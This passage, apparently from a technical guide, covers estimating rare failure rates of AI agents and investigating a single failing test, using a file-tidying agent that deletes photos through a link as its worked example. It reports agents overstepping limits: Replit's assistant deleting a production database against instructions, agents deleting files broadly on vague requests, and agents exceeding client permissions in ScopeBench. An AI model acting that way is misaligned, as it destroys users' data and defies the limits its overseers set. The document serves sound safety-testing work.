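Setting $\alpha$ to −1 gives the fine-tuned model and 0 gives the earlier one. Higher values exaggerate the difference between them. Suppose a failure depends on one token whose probability is 1 in 1,000 before fine-tuning and 1 in 10,000 after. At $\alpha = 1$ the probability rises to about 1 in 100, and at $\alpha = 2$ to about 1 in 11. At $\alpha = 3$ it is only 1 in 2, because a probability can't keep growing tenfold as it approaches 1.

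ALE therefore has to find a setting where failures are common but still growing at a steady rate. To avoid the work of judging outputs at every setting, it generates a small number at each, usually 128, and uses their token probabilities to calculate how far the amplified model has moved from the earlier one. This roughly indicates how the failure rate grows, and ALE picks a setting near the end of the range where growth is steady.

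To *estimate* the original rate, ALE generates 1,024 outputs at that setting, $\alpha^*$, and judges them all. The share that fail is $\hat P_*$. The token probabilities also show how quickly each failing output becomes more likely as $\alpha$ rises, and the average over the failures is the slope $\hat s$ of the log failure rate. The estimate for another setting $\beta$ is then

$$\hat P(\beta) = \hat P_*\,e^{(\beta-\alpha^*)\hat s}.$$

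In the running example, the model writes code to compare two secret tokens. The code should take equally long whatever the tokens are, since timing differences can leak information. At $\alpha^* = 4.5$, 124 of the 1,024 outputs (12%) used an unsafe comparison. If the slope were 1.5, the rate for the fine-tuned model would be $0.12 \times e^{-5.5\times1.5}$, or about 1 in 32,000. A slope of 1.65 would make it about 1 in 72,000, so a 10% increase in the slope more than halves the estimated rate. The method also assumes that the slope is constant from $\alpha^*$ to the fine-tuned model, which the tester can't check from the amplified outputs.

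Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 targets, each a particular failure of a particular model on a fixed prompt. ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of the targets. The researchers estimate that ALE can measure failure rates down to about 1 in 100,000, where counting failures directly can take hundreds of thousands of outputs. For the shorter tasks, ALE needed about 2,600 unjudged outputs per case in addition to the 1,024 judged ones.

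The comparison includes only targets with at least five failures in the direct count, because rarer ones have no reliable reference. It therefore can't show how well ALE works for failures too rare to count. One of the four misses was an estimate about eight times too low, at a true rate of 8 in 100,000. An underestimate makes a model look safer than it is. The failures in that direct count were doubtful, though, because the code had loaded files safely and failed the benchmark's security test by not catching an error.

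As a cross-check, ALE also reweights the same 1,024 outputs by importance sampling. Reweighting was usually more accurate than extrapolation when amplification reproduced nearly all the ways the model fails. For one target, though, the amplified model wrote none of the failing programs found in the direct count, and reweighting gave a rate 77 times too low, while extrapolation was 31% too high.

*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, by Pernice and Aranguri, describes an earlier method that also mixes a model with a less safe version of itself, but judges outputs at several settings of the mix and fits a line through the failure rates. Reichherzer and colleagues found that, with the same number of judged outputs, a four-point fit of this kind was typically wrong by a factor of 2.11, compared with 1.35 for ALE.

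### Scoring the estimates

Researchers can test these methods on events whose true rate they know, but they need a way to score the errors. Squared error is a poor choice because it barely penalizes an estimate of zero. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, that estimate has a squared error of only one in ten billion. Comparing the logarithms of the estimated and true rates penalizes a tenfold error equally, whatever the true rate, but it gives an estimate of zero an infinite penalty, so a single zero makes a method's average score useless.

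Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that avoids both problems. If the true rate is $q$ and the estimate is $p$, the penalty is

$$\int_q^p \frac{t-q}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

The penalty is zero only if the estimate is exactly right. The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent $\alpha$, which is unrelated to the one in ALE, sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. At $\alpha = 1.5$, an estimate ten times too low gets about the same penalty as one ten times too high. Raising $\alpha$ to 2 makes the penalty for the low estimate nearly five times that for the high one. If $\varepsilon$ is also one thousandth of the true rate, the penalty for an estimate of zero is about 150 times that for an estimate ten times too low.

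Underestimates deserve the heavier penalty when a developer will use the estimate to decide whether to release a model, because they may let a dangerous failure reach users, which is worse than delaying a safe release. An estimate of zero is the most extreme underestimate, since it implies that the failure will never happen at any scale. Parulekar and Liu leave the exponent adjustable because some users care more about false alarms, and a value below 1.5 penalises overestimates more heavily.

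The choice of how to penalize errors can change which method looks best. One study tested methods for estimating how often very small models rank a given token first, at rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. With equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, the study's own method usually beat its strongest rival. With heavy penalties for underestimates, the rival did better because its estimates tended to be too high. Two methods that search for triggering inputs often found none and returned zero.

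Researchers can use these scores to choose a method, but computing them requires the true rate, so an agent's owner can't use them to check a particular estimate.

### When to stay with plain sampling

| Method | Sampling in one published test | Access to the model | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 10,000 runs for an upper bound of 0.03% | Ability to run it | Text and agents |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | 500 outputs for rates near 1 in 10,000 | Internal activity and token probabilities | Harmful answers to queries |
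| Importance sampling (Yang and colleagues) | 128 outputs per estimate, after training | Full weights | Text from two small models |
| Tail forecasting | 900 queries to forecast 90,000 | Token probabilities, or many outputs per query | Text and multiple-choice answers |
| Weighted ensemble | 14,336 outputs for a rate near 1 in 81,000 | Ability to pause and copy outputs; internal activity for best results | Stories and harmful requests |
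| ALE | 1,024 judged outputs and about 2,600 unjudged | Token probabilities before and after fine-tuning | Short pieces of code |

Of the methods in the table, only plain sampling has evidence from agents that use tools. Yang and colleagues motivate their work with the example of an agent deleting a production database, but they tested only text. Jones and colleagues asked models to choose actions in multiple-choice questions, and they caution that the answers might not match what a model does with more open-ended prompts.

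Importance sampling would be especially hard to use on long agent runs. A run's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios, so if each ratio were off by 1% in the same direction, the weight of a 2,000-token run would be off by a factor of about 440 million. Weighted ensembles would need to copy the agent's virtual machine as well as its text at every checkpoint, or the copied runs would interfere with one another's files. This is feasible but adds overhead to each run.

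For most owners of agents, 10,000 plain runs are still the better choice. They often rent the model from another company and may not have access to its weights or token probabilities. A plain test also records every way the agent breaks the rule, including ways nobody thought of, whereas amplification may make one kind of failure more common and leave another as rare as before. If the conditions in the previous section hold, a clean result also gives an upper bound on the failure rate with a stated confidence level. A forecast that was within a factor of ten in 86% of past tests offers no such guarantee for a new agent.

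Plain sampling is also good enough for many failures that people call rare. If an agent fails once in 1,000 runs, 10,000 runs will produce about ten failures, and the measured rate will typically be within a third of the true one. If the highest tolerable failure rate is 1 in 1,000, there is little reason to accept the extra assumptions that rare-event methods need.

The specialised methods are most useful to a developer who controls the model. Suppose the model passes 10,000 examples without a failure both before and after fine-tuning. The developer can't tell from these results whether fine-tuning made the failure rarer. If the failure occurs in short outputs like those Reichherzer and colleagues tested, ALE can estimate its rate in both versions from a single batch of 1,024 judged outputs.

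## What a single failure shows

A single example in which an agent deletes a file outside the named folder refutes the rule that it never does, although no number of clean examples can prove the rule. A tester who starts out 50% sure that the failure rate is zero may be 99.99% sure after 10,000 clean examples. If the agent wrongly deletes a file in the next example, that probability drops to zero and stays there however many later examples pass.

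This holds only if the violation is real. The agent must have deleted the file in a situation the rule covers, and the checker must apply the rule the owner meant. Until someone has looked at the recording, a failing case may be a false alarm.

### One failure in 10,000

If the rule only limits how often violations occur, one failure doesn't settle the matter, and the tester has to work out which failure rates fit the result. The lower end of a 95% interval is the rate at which a test would have a 2.5% chance of at least one failure. The upper end is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of at most one:

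$$1-(1-p_{\text{low}})^n = 0.025, \qquad (1-p_{\text{high}})^n + n\,p_{\text{high}}(1-p_{\text{high}})^{n-1} = 0.025.$$

For one failure in 10,000 examples, the interval runs from about 2.5 to 557 failures per million. If 1,000 people each run the tidying agent once a day, one of them would lose a file every 13 months at the lower end and every two days at the upper end.

The formulas assume that the tester chose the number of examples in advance and ran them all. A tester who stops at the first failure, on example 40, should not report a failure rate of 1 in 40, because rates from about 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 11 would fit that result.

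Describing one failure in 10,000 as "99.99% passed" is accurate but misleading. It suggests a failure rate of exactly 0.01%, when the true rate could be 40 times lower or more than five times higher. It also treats every folder as equally likely to cause a failure. If the agent failed in a folder with a "~" file, and only 200 of the test folders had one, the other 9,800 passes are hardly relevant to how it handles such files.

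The percentage also leaves out what happened in the failing case. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object that success rates don't distinguish harmless formatting errors from deleted files. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, with low, medium and high severity weighted 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that made one disastrous deletion in 10,000 tasks would score 0.9999, the same as an agent that committed four low-severity violations. They leave this score out of their overall reliability rating because an average can hide a rare disaster, and they treat safety as a hard constraint that must not worsen.

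### The argument for investigating first

The case for putting a failing example ahead of other work goes like this:

1. One violation of the property in real use would do serious harm.
2. The failing case shows that the failure rate is above zero.
3. The agent will face more situations in use than the test contained.
4. Reading one case costs little compared with the harm.
5. Therefore someone should investigate the case before doing other work.

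The first premise holds by definition for a high-stakes property. Whether a property is high-stakes depends partly on whether a person approves the agent's actions. Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. A person who had to approve each command could have stopped it. Rabanser and colleagues cite this incident and recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents that act without such approval. The owner should decide which rules are high-stakes before the test, because it is tempting to dismiss a rule as unimportant after the agent breaks it.

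A genuine violation shows that the agent's failure rate is above zero for the generator's mix of situations. It shows the same for real use only if users can encounter the situation where the agent failed.

Exposure often exceeds the sample, though rarely for an agent with a single user. The argument can survive without this premise. With a uniform prior, after one failure in 10,000 examples, the chance that the next $m$ runs are all clean is about

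$$\left(\frac{10{,}000}{10{,}000+m}\right)^2.$$

After one failure, the chance of no failures in another 10,000 runs is 25%, compared with 50% after a clean test. One person using the agent for a year has a 7% chance of losing a file. If the loss could be a folder of family photos, that risk is reason enough to read the failed case.

Reading a case takes some effort, though usually not much. Maaz and colleagues had an AI agent write property tests for Python packages. They paid three experts to review its most serious findings, which took an average of one hour per bug, and then checked the findings again themselves. An agent's run can also be long. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), runs averaged 61 steps, and two people who looked for the step that went wrong agreed on only 15 of 30 failed runs.

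With a deleted file, the first reading is easier because the reader knows which file disappeared and only has to find the command that removed it. This is quick enough to justify checking at once whether the violation is genuine. Explaining why the agent chose that command may take days, so the harm has to justify continuing the investigation.

### Most alarms may be false

The most damaging objection is that a failing case of a very rare failure is probably a mistake by the checker. Suppose the agent breaks the rule once in 10,000 runs, and the checker catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 0.1% of good runs. A test of 10,000 examples then produces 0.9 true alarms and 10 false ones on average, so only about 8% of the alarms are real. If $s$ is the share of violations that the checker catches and $f$ is the share of good runs that it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are real is

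$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}.$$

The same checker looks much better when failures are common:

| True failure rate | True alarms in 10,000 runs | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09 | 10 | 0.9% |

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) measured false alarms from an AI agent that wrote property tests for ordinary code. They reviewed 50 of the agent's 984 bug reports and judged 56% of the sample valid, with a 95% interval of 42% to 70%. They judged only 32% both valid and worth reporting. The reviewers often disagreed before they discussed the cases, with an agreement score of 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

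Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, tried the same tool on ten programs, including databases and compilers. Of 30 failures they sampled, nine were real (30%, with an interval of 17% to 48%). Of 30 from a second tool, which doesn't run or correct its own tests, four were real (13%, with an interval of 5% to 30%). The 56% and the 30% aren't directly comparable because Maaz and colleagues sampled reports that their agent had already judged to be bugs, leaving out the 20% that a model scored lowest, while Naziri and colleagues sampled failures from the finished tests.

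In these studies, false alarms usually came from tests that used an invalid input or checked a property the program was never meant to have. One test required a function that calculates the date of Easter to return a Sunday. It sometimes returned another day for the older Julian calendar, which the maintainers explained was intended. The tidying agent's test could go wrong in the same way if a user writes "tidy Downloads and delete the old copy on my Desktop". The checker would find a file missing outside Downloads, even though the user had asked the agent to delete it.

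When a language model checks an agent's behaviour, the checker's verdict can also be wrong. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave agents security tasks that they could finish only by going beyond what the client had permitted, and used a model to judge whether they did. An expert then labelled 100 of the runs without seeing the model's verdicts. The expert found real violations in 36 of the 50 runs the model had flagged (72%) and in none of the 50 it had cleared.

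The judge was right so often partly because violations were common, at an estimated 13% to 66% of runs depending on the model. Caldwell and colleagues estimate that it correctly cleared 90.5% of the good runs. If only one run in 10,000 were a violation, a judge that wrongly flagged 9.5% of good runs would raise about 950 false alarms for each real violation. Good runs of a tidying agent may be easier to clear, since the agents in that study were under heavy pressure to break the rules. But in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, judges based on GPT-6 flagged a mistake in eight of ten successful runs, while one human reader flagged none and the other flagged one.

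A better checker is the best remedy. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that use tools, compared several ways of labelling runs. Labels based only on the agent's final reply matched the benchmark's final labels in 71% of cases. Labels from a model that judged the run matched in 86%, and combining the judge with checks of the actions the agent had carried out raised this to 96%. A 4% error rate would still mean 400 wrong labels in 10,000 runs, whether false alarms or missed failures, so a rule about rare events needs a stricter checker. For deletions, comparing file lists can be strict enough. If that comparison wrongly flagged only one good run in a million, about 99% of the alarms in the example above would be real.

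Even with the worse checker, the objection is a reason to read the case before believing an alarm, but the tester shouldn't ignore the alarm. It raises the probability that the run contains a violation from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 12. Reading 12 cases at an hour each is worthwhile to find one way in which the agent destroys files, but not to find one badly formatted reply.

### The situation looks unrealistic

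A developer may also accept that the agent broke the rule but argue that no user would ever meet such a situation. This objection has some force, because testers deliberately design generators to produce awkward folders. If the generator builds a folder that no operating system allows, the input is invalid and the failing case is a false alarm. If the situation is possible but extremely rare, it may add almost nothing to the failure rate in real use.

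However, people are bad at guessing which inputs are unrealistic. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with ordinary computer tasks and had a model alter the instructions slightly. Other models rejected any version that looked unrealistic or asked for harm. The researchers ran an agent on each instruction and revised it up to ten times if nothing went wrong. In one group of tasks, this led Claude 4.5 Haiku to do something harmful for up to 72.5% of the starting instructions. For example, vague requests to clean up led an agent to delete much more than it should have.

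Human reviewers upheld 79.5% of the harmful verdicts they checked and 98% of the harmless ones, so false alarms don't explain the result. The 72.5% comes from a deliberate search, so it doesn't estimate how often users would see such harm, but it does show that an agent can fail on requests an ordinary user might type. *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026) found similar failures in a smaller set of 34 cases. Whenever the instructions were ambiguous, the agent guessed what the user wanted and took drastic action, such as deleting files broadly, without asking first.

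A strange input can also expose a fault that more ordinary inputs would trigger later. Dakwala's *Property-Based Testing Caught a Security Bug I Never Would Have Found* describes a test of code that stored passwords for online services under each service's name. On the 75th of 100 examples, the generator tried the name `__proto__`, which has a special meaning in JavaScript, and the code failed to return what it had stored. The testing library's developers had deliberately included that name in the generator because it often causes bugs. An attacker could not have exploited the fault in the program as it stood, but Kiro, the AI coding tool that had written the program, fixed it because a later change could have made it dangerous.

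Calling a failing example unrealistic is therefore a poor reason not to investigate it, because deciding whether it is unrealistic takes an investigation, such as checking how many users have a "~" file.

### A language model never reaches zero

Developers may object that an agent built on a language model always has a tiny chance of breaking a rule, so every sufficiently large test will fail, and a failing case shows only that the test was large. An agent that breaks the rule once in 10,000 runs nearly always passes a test of 100 examples, but it passes a test of 100,000 only about once in 22,000 attempts. If a failing case blocks the release, developers have a reason to keep their tests small.

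That incentive is real, but it comes from treating "no failures" as the standard. One failure in 10,000 examples gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.047%, while a clean result on 100 examples gives a bound of about 3%. The larger test is much better evidence that failures are rare, even though it found one. For a rule about a rate, the tester can allow for some failures by planning a larger test. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes roughly:

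| Failures allowed | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,760 |

The tester has to pick a row before starting. Suppose the tester plans for 3,000 clean examples, sees one failure, and extends the test to 4,750. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass this procedure 7.6% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

The individual failure is still worth examining. A rate of 1 in 10,000 might mean that the agent has a tiny chance of deleting the wrong file in every folder, or that it deletes the wrong file every time in one folder layout out of 10,000. The developer can repair the second fault, which would otherwise make users with that layout lose files on every run. Both faults produce the same number of failures on average, so the tester has to look at the failing case to tell them apart. For a high-stakes rule, blocking the deletion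 in the harness can deal with either fault.

### People stop reading alarms

If the checker from the false-alarm example runs every night, it will produce about 330 alarms a month, 27 of them real. The staff will soon learn that an alarm is almost always false, and by the third week someone will close a real one without reading it. A policy of stopping all other work for each failing case could therefore make the agent less safe than a less demanding policy that people follow.

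This is a good reason to keep the list of high-stakes properties short and to reduce the number of cases people have to read. Naziri and colleagues grouped failures with the same error type and message, ignoring details such as numbers. In their search for bugs to report, a model discarded likely false alarms and merged duplicates, and the researchers read each remaining candidate before reporting it. Of 180 reports, maintainers had confirmed 109 and rejected three, and 68 were still awaiting an answer. Ranking reports also helped Maaz and colleagues. Of the 21 reports with the top score, 18 were valid.

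These filters suit people who report bugs to strangers, because a false report wastes a maintainer's time. Maaz and colleagues dropped any finding that even one of their three reviewers was unsure about. The owner of a tidying agent should be more reluctant to discard doubtful cases, because a real deletion may be among them. Naziri and colleagues didn't review what the model had discarded, so the number of real bugs among those cases is unknown. For a high-stakes rule, it is safer to group alarms and read at least one from each group. If most of the false alarms have one cause, such as a temporary file that the operating system removes, the tester can correct the checker and rerun it on the old recordings.

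### Investigate, hold or declare

A failing case raises three decisions that need different amounts of evidence: whether to investigate now, whether to hold the release, and whether to declare the property broken. Arguments about the case often go wrong because people treat these as one decision.

| Decision | Alarm that nobody has read | Confirmed violation, cause unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate now | Yes | Yes |
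| Hold the release | Yes, until someone has read the case | Yes, unless a safeguard already prevents the harm |
| Declare the property broken | No | Yes for "never"; for a rate, only if the count is too high |

One unexplained failing case of a high-stakes property is enough to start an investigation. It also justifies a short hold if the release would expose users to irreversible harm before anyone has read the case. Suppose reading the case takes two days and the violation turns out to be real. A hold would delay the release by those two days. If the agent were instead released to 1,000 daily users, together they would lose about one file at the upper end of the interval and almost certainly none at the lower end.

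If people already use an earlier version, the tester should run that version in the same situation. If that version also deletes the file, holding back the update won't protect users from this failure, and the owner has to decide whether to restrict the version in use.

One confirmed violation of the intended rule is enough to show that the agent doesn't always follow it, even if nobody yet knows why the violation happened. If the recording shows the agent deleting a photo outside Downloads that the user wanted to keep, then "the agent never does this" is false. If the rule instead limits how often violations may happen, one failure in 10,000 runs is usually too little evidence that the agent exceeds the limit. An owner who tolerates one violation in 1,000 runs has no reason to call the rule broken after that result. An owner who tolerates only one in a million does have a reason, because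 at that rate a test of 10,000 runs would have only a 1% chance of any failure.

A single failure matters less when the stakes are low. Suppose the agent should list the files it moved as bullet points, the owner accepts a formatting mistake in one reply out of 200, and the test finds one in 10,000. The interval is the same as for one deleted file, but its upper end is far below the owner's limit, so the tester can record the mistake, release the agent and look into it when there is time. But if a backup program reads that list to decide which files to copy, someone could lose a file because of a missing bullet point, and the formatting rule would be high-stakes too.

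A record that contains only "pass" or "fail" can't support these decisions. Caldwell and colleagues acknowledge that their own yes-or-no label hides how severe a violation was and whether anyone could reverse it. For each failing case, the tester should also note what the agent changed, whether the user could restore it, and whether a safeguard stopped the action before it did damage.

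## Investigating a failing case and testing the fix

Suppose the tidying agent's test of 10,000 examples produces one failing case. The user told the agent to "free some space in Downloads". Downloads held several hundred files and a link named Holiday, which leads to a folder of photos elsewhere on the disk. The agent looked for large items, found 9 gigabytes under Holiday and ran `rm Downloads/Holiday/*`. The path starts with Downloads, but the command deleted the photos in the linked folder.

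An investigation of this case has nine steps:

1. Save the full record of the run.
2. Hold whatever depends on the property.
3. Check by hand whether the agent broke the rule.
4. Rerun the same situation.
5. Shrink it to the simplest one that still fails.
6. Vary it to find out how wide the failure is.
7. Find the cause.
8. Decide what to change.
9. Write down what happened.

### Saving the record

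The test program normally wipes the virtual machine after each example. After a failure it should keep the machine, along with everything a tester needs to repeat the run:

- the exact version of the model, not just its name
- the prompt and the settings, such as the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are
- the seed that produced the folder and, if the provider offers one, the seed for the model's own choices
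- every command and every tool output, in order
- a copy of the disk from before the run, and ideally one from just before each deletion

Even with the same seed, a model can give different outputs if the server processes its requests in different batches. In *AGENT-RISK*, a paper on assessing changes to agents from existing logs, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend that logs also record how the server ran the model. One of their experiments shows why the saved disk matters. A second agent took over a workspace from a first one and broke the rules in 11.5% of live runs. The rate was 17.8% when the researchers tested the second agent in a clean workspace, and about 11.9% when they started it from a copy of the workspace it would have inherited.

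Meanwhile, the owner pauses the release and anything else that relies on the rule, such as a plan to let the agent run overnight without anyone approving its deletions. Other agents that use the same model and file tools may have the same fault.

### Checking the run by hand

Drug makers face a similar problem when a sample of a medicine fails a laboratory test. *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes how to handle such a result. The guidance isn't binding, but the regulations behind it require an investigation of every failure, even if the manufacturer has already rejected the batch.

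In the first phase, a supervisor looks only for laboratory mistakes. The supervisor should start without assuming a cause, discuss the procedure with the analyst, and then examine the raw data, calculations, instruments and chemicals. This should happen before anyone throws away the tested solutions, because a suspected dilution error is much easier to confirm on the original material.

The person who checks the tidying agent's run can do much the same:

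- Compare the two disk copies to confirm that the photos existed before the run and not after it.
- Find the command that removed them, since another program on the machine could have done it.
- Read the whole conversation, in case the user asked the agent to delete the photos.
- Decide whether the rule covers the case.

The last check shows that the violation is real. The rule exists to protect files that the user keeps outside Downloads, and someone who wants to free space in Downloads doesn't expect to lose a photo collection. But a developer could argue that the agent stayed within the folder because Holiday is inside Downloads, so the owner should clarify that the rule refers to the place where a file is stored, whatever link leads there.

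The FDA lets a laboratory discard a failing result only if it has found and documented an event in the test that caused the failure. The same standard suits a checker's alarms, because otherwise a busy developer can dismiss any of them on the suspicion that the test was wrong.

### Rerunning the case

The tester next restores the disk and runs the agent again from the same starting point, with fresh random choices. Suppose the agent deletes the photos in 10% of such runs. Then five reruns will all pass 59% of the time ($0.9^5 = 0.59$), and a tester who stops there may dismiss the failure as a fluke. For a 95% chance of seeing it again, the number of reruns $k$ has to satisfy

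$$1 - 0.9^k \ge 0.95,$$

which takes 29 reruns.

| Failure rate in this situation | Chance that five reruns all pass | Reruns for a 95% chance of another failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

The tester doesn't know the failure rate beforehand, so the number of reruns should depend on the lowest rate that would matter. If 3 of 29 reruns fail, the failure rate in this situation is probably between 2% and 27%. This estimate excludes the original failure, since that failure is why the tester chose the situation.

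Reruns also help distinguish a fault in one kind of folder from a tiny chance of failure in every folder. An agent that fails once in 10,000 runs, whatever the folder, would pass all 29 reruns 99.7% of the time. If several reruns fail, something about this folder or instruction makes the agent more likely to fail.

If all 29 pass, the tester can rerun the case from a later point. Perhaps the agent turns to Holiday in only one run out of five, and then deletes its contents half the time. Restoring the disk and the conversation from just before the `rm` command would raise the failure rate from 10% to 50%, so five reruns would be enough.

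### Why passing reruns don't cancel the failure

When the first phase finds no laboratory error, the FDA expects a full investigation, with "the highest priority", of the production records, earlier occurrences of the problem and other batches that might share it, including those already on sale.

The laboratory may retest the original sample, often with a second analyst, but it must set the maximum number of retests in advance. FDA inspectors had found firms repeating a test until it passed and then ignoring the failure, a practice the agency calls "testing into compliance". Unless someone has found an error in the first test, passing retests are not a scientific reason to discard the failing result, and every result counts in the decision about the batch.

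Averaging the results can hide a failure in the same way. In the FDA's example, a drug has to measure between 90% and 110%. A first result of 89% and retests of 90% and 91% average 90%, which would pass, although the retests support the low first result. Results of 80%, 85% and 105% also average 90%, but they vary so much that the measurements may be unreliable.

All this applies quite well to agents. The tester should look for errors in the test first, choose the number of reruns before starting, and report "4 failures in 30 runs, including the original" instead of "passed on rerun".

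The analogy does not extend to what a passing rerun means. The FDA describes a batch that measured 89.5%, just under the limit, and then between 98.8% and 99.1% in seven retests. Nobody found a laboratory error, but the production records were normal and other tests agreed with the retests. The manufacturer might reasonably conclude that the first result was wrong and release the batch, because all eight measurements are of the same well-mixed material, which has one true strength.

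An agent's outcome can vary from run to run, so no single outcome is the true one. If the agent deletes the photos 10% of the time, it has a 48% chance of passing seven reruns in a row, and passing them doesn't restore the photos it deleted in the first run. A better comparison is the test for content uniformity, which checks whether individual tablets contain the right dose. The FDA rules out averaging and outlier tests for content uniformity because an unusual value may be an accurate measurement of a product that varies.

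Another difference is that a laboratory has a limited amount of the original sample, while a tester can rebuild the same folder as often as the budget allows. More reruns help measure how often the agent fails, as long as nobody uses the passes to dismiss the original failure.

### Replay and flaky failures

Property-testing libraries do some of this work automatically. Hypothesis saves each failing input and tries it again at the start of the next run, as its guide *Replaying failed tests* explains. In the guide's example, a test that takes up to a few seconds to fail the first time fails instantly the second time. If a saved input still fails, Hypothesis starts shrinking it immediately. Colleagues can share saved failures through a common database.

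Upgrading the library or editing the test can make the database drop saved failures, and on a CI server it saves nothing by default. The developers recommend writing any input that should run every time into the test with `@example`.

When a failing input passes on replay, Hypothesis raises an error about the test, because its database and shrinking work only if the same input always gives the same result. Programmers call such tests flaky. Common causes are files left over from an earlier input, random numbers that the library doesn't control, and network timing. According to *Flaky tests*, a guide from pytest, another Python testing tool, developers can come to distrust flaky tests and then overlook real failures.

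A tester of an agent should also rule out faults in the test, but the model's random choices are part of the product. If one run in ten deletes the photos, one in ten users with this folder and this request will lose them. Fixing the model's seed makes the test repeatable but doesn't make users' runs any safer.

Replay tools built for ordinary code can mislead here. After a change, Schemathesis can replay every recorded failure and mark each one "fixed" or "failed". A tool that replayed the photo case once would mark it "fixed" nine times out of ten, even if nobody had changed anything.

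A tester can still use Hypothesis with a live agent by having the test function record violations and then finish normally. Hypothesis generates the folders but doesn't detect any failures, so a separate program reruns and shrinks the failing cases.

### Shrinking the case

The folder that triggers the failure has hundreds of files, most of which probably have nothing to do with it. Shrinking removes those irrelevant files. The Hypothesis documentation illustrates shrinking with a test that fails on any list containing a nonzero number. The library first found the list −1198601713, −67, 116, −29578, then cut it to its first number, and finally reduced that number to 1.

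To shrink the photo case, the tester removes half of the files, runs the agent again and keeps the smaller folder if the agent still deletes the photos. One run isn't enough to decide, because at a failure rate of 10% it would pass nine times out of ten even if the removed files were irrelevant, and the tester would put them back unnecessarily. In *Practical Automatic Lightweight Nondeterminism and Flaky Test Detection and Debugging for Python*, Groce and Holmes list shrinking failing tests among the things that nondeterminism makes harder.

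If the tester runs each simplification up to 29 times, they will wrongly reject only about 5% of the simplifications that leave the failure rate unchanged. They can stop at the first failure, which takes about ten runs on average when the removed files were irrelevant. Forty simplifications then take at most 1,160 runs, which cost $35 at three cents each or $5,800 at $5 each. At the higher price, it makes sense to restart from just before the deletion or to settle for a roughly minimal case.

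The tester also has to check that each smaller case fails in the same way. If the agent deletes a tax return for some other reason, that is a second fault, which the tester should investigate separately.

### Finding how wide the failure is

Suppose the case shrinks to one PDF, the Holiday link and the one-sentence instruction. The next step is to find out which of these details matter. Hypothesis runs a small experiment to check this for its own shrunk examples. For a test that divides $x$ by $y$ and fails at $x = 0$, $y = 0$, it reports that $x$ could have been any other value, so the programmer knows to look at $y$.

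For the agent, the tester changes one detail at a time and runs each version 100 times. The figures here are invented.

| Change to the shrunk case | Runs in which the agent deleted the photos |
|---|---|
| None | 11 of 100 |
| Link named Summer instead of Holiday | 12 of 100 |
| Link leads to Documents instead of the photos | 9 of 100 (deleted documents) |
| "Tidy up Downloads" instead of "free some space" | 2 of 100 |
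| Folder listing marks links as links | 0 of 100 |

The first three rows are too close to tell apart, so the link's name and destination probably don't matter. The instruction seems to matter. The fault therefore affects anyone who has a large folder linked into Downloads and asks for more space. If that describes one session in 1,000, and the agent fails in 10% of those sessions, the overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000.

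### From the cause to a decision

The last row of the table points to the cause. In the failing runs, the agent measured folder sizes with a command that follows links, and nothing in the output showed that Holiday was a link. When the tester changed the output to mark links, the failures stopped. Changing the suspected cause and running the agent again tests the explanation directly. Asking the agent why it deleted the photos would be quicker, but its answer may be a plausible story it made up afterwards.

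The owner then chooses among several fixes. A line in the prompt could warn the agent about links. The listing could mark them, as in the experiment. The permission filter could work out where a file is really stored before it allows a deletion, or the operating system could make everything outside Downloads read-only. Read-only access gives the best protection because it also blocks ways of deleting those files that nobody has thought of. Marking the links is still useful because it keeps the agent from trying deletions that the system will block.

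When nobody finds the cause of a failure, the FDA calls the investigation inconclusive and says that drug makers should give the failing result full consideration in their decision and err on the side of caution. The owner of an agent can do better than a drug maker, because the system can block a deletion even if nobody knows why the model attempted it.

The written record should include what started the investigation, the possible causes, the evidence for the cause chosen, any earlier occurrences and the correction, which are roughly the items in the FDA's list. For an agent, it should also give the version tested and the number of reruns, including those that passed.

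### Fixes that fit only the failing case

Suppose the developer adds "Never delete anything in a folder called Holiday" to the prompt. The agent now passes the failing case every time, but it still deletes the photos of a user whose link is called Summer. Few developers would write a rule this crude, but subtler versions of the mistake are easy to make. For example, a filter that refuses `rm` on any path through a link stops the recorded command, yet the agent can still delete the same photos with a Python script.

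Cases that the developer hasn't seen can expose a fix that fits the known examples but misses the underlying fault. Before work on the fix begins, the tester generates perhaps 600 variations of the failing case and hides half of them. The developer can use the other 300 freely. If the repaired agent passes all of these but fails 8% of the hidden ones, the developer has fitted the fix to the visible examples. If it passes all 300 hidden cases, the upper bound on its failure rate for this kind of situation is 1%.

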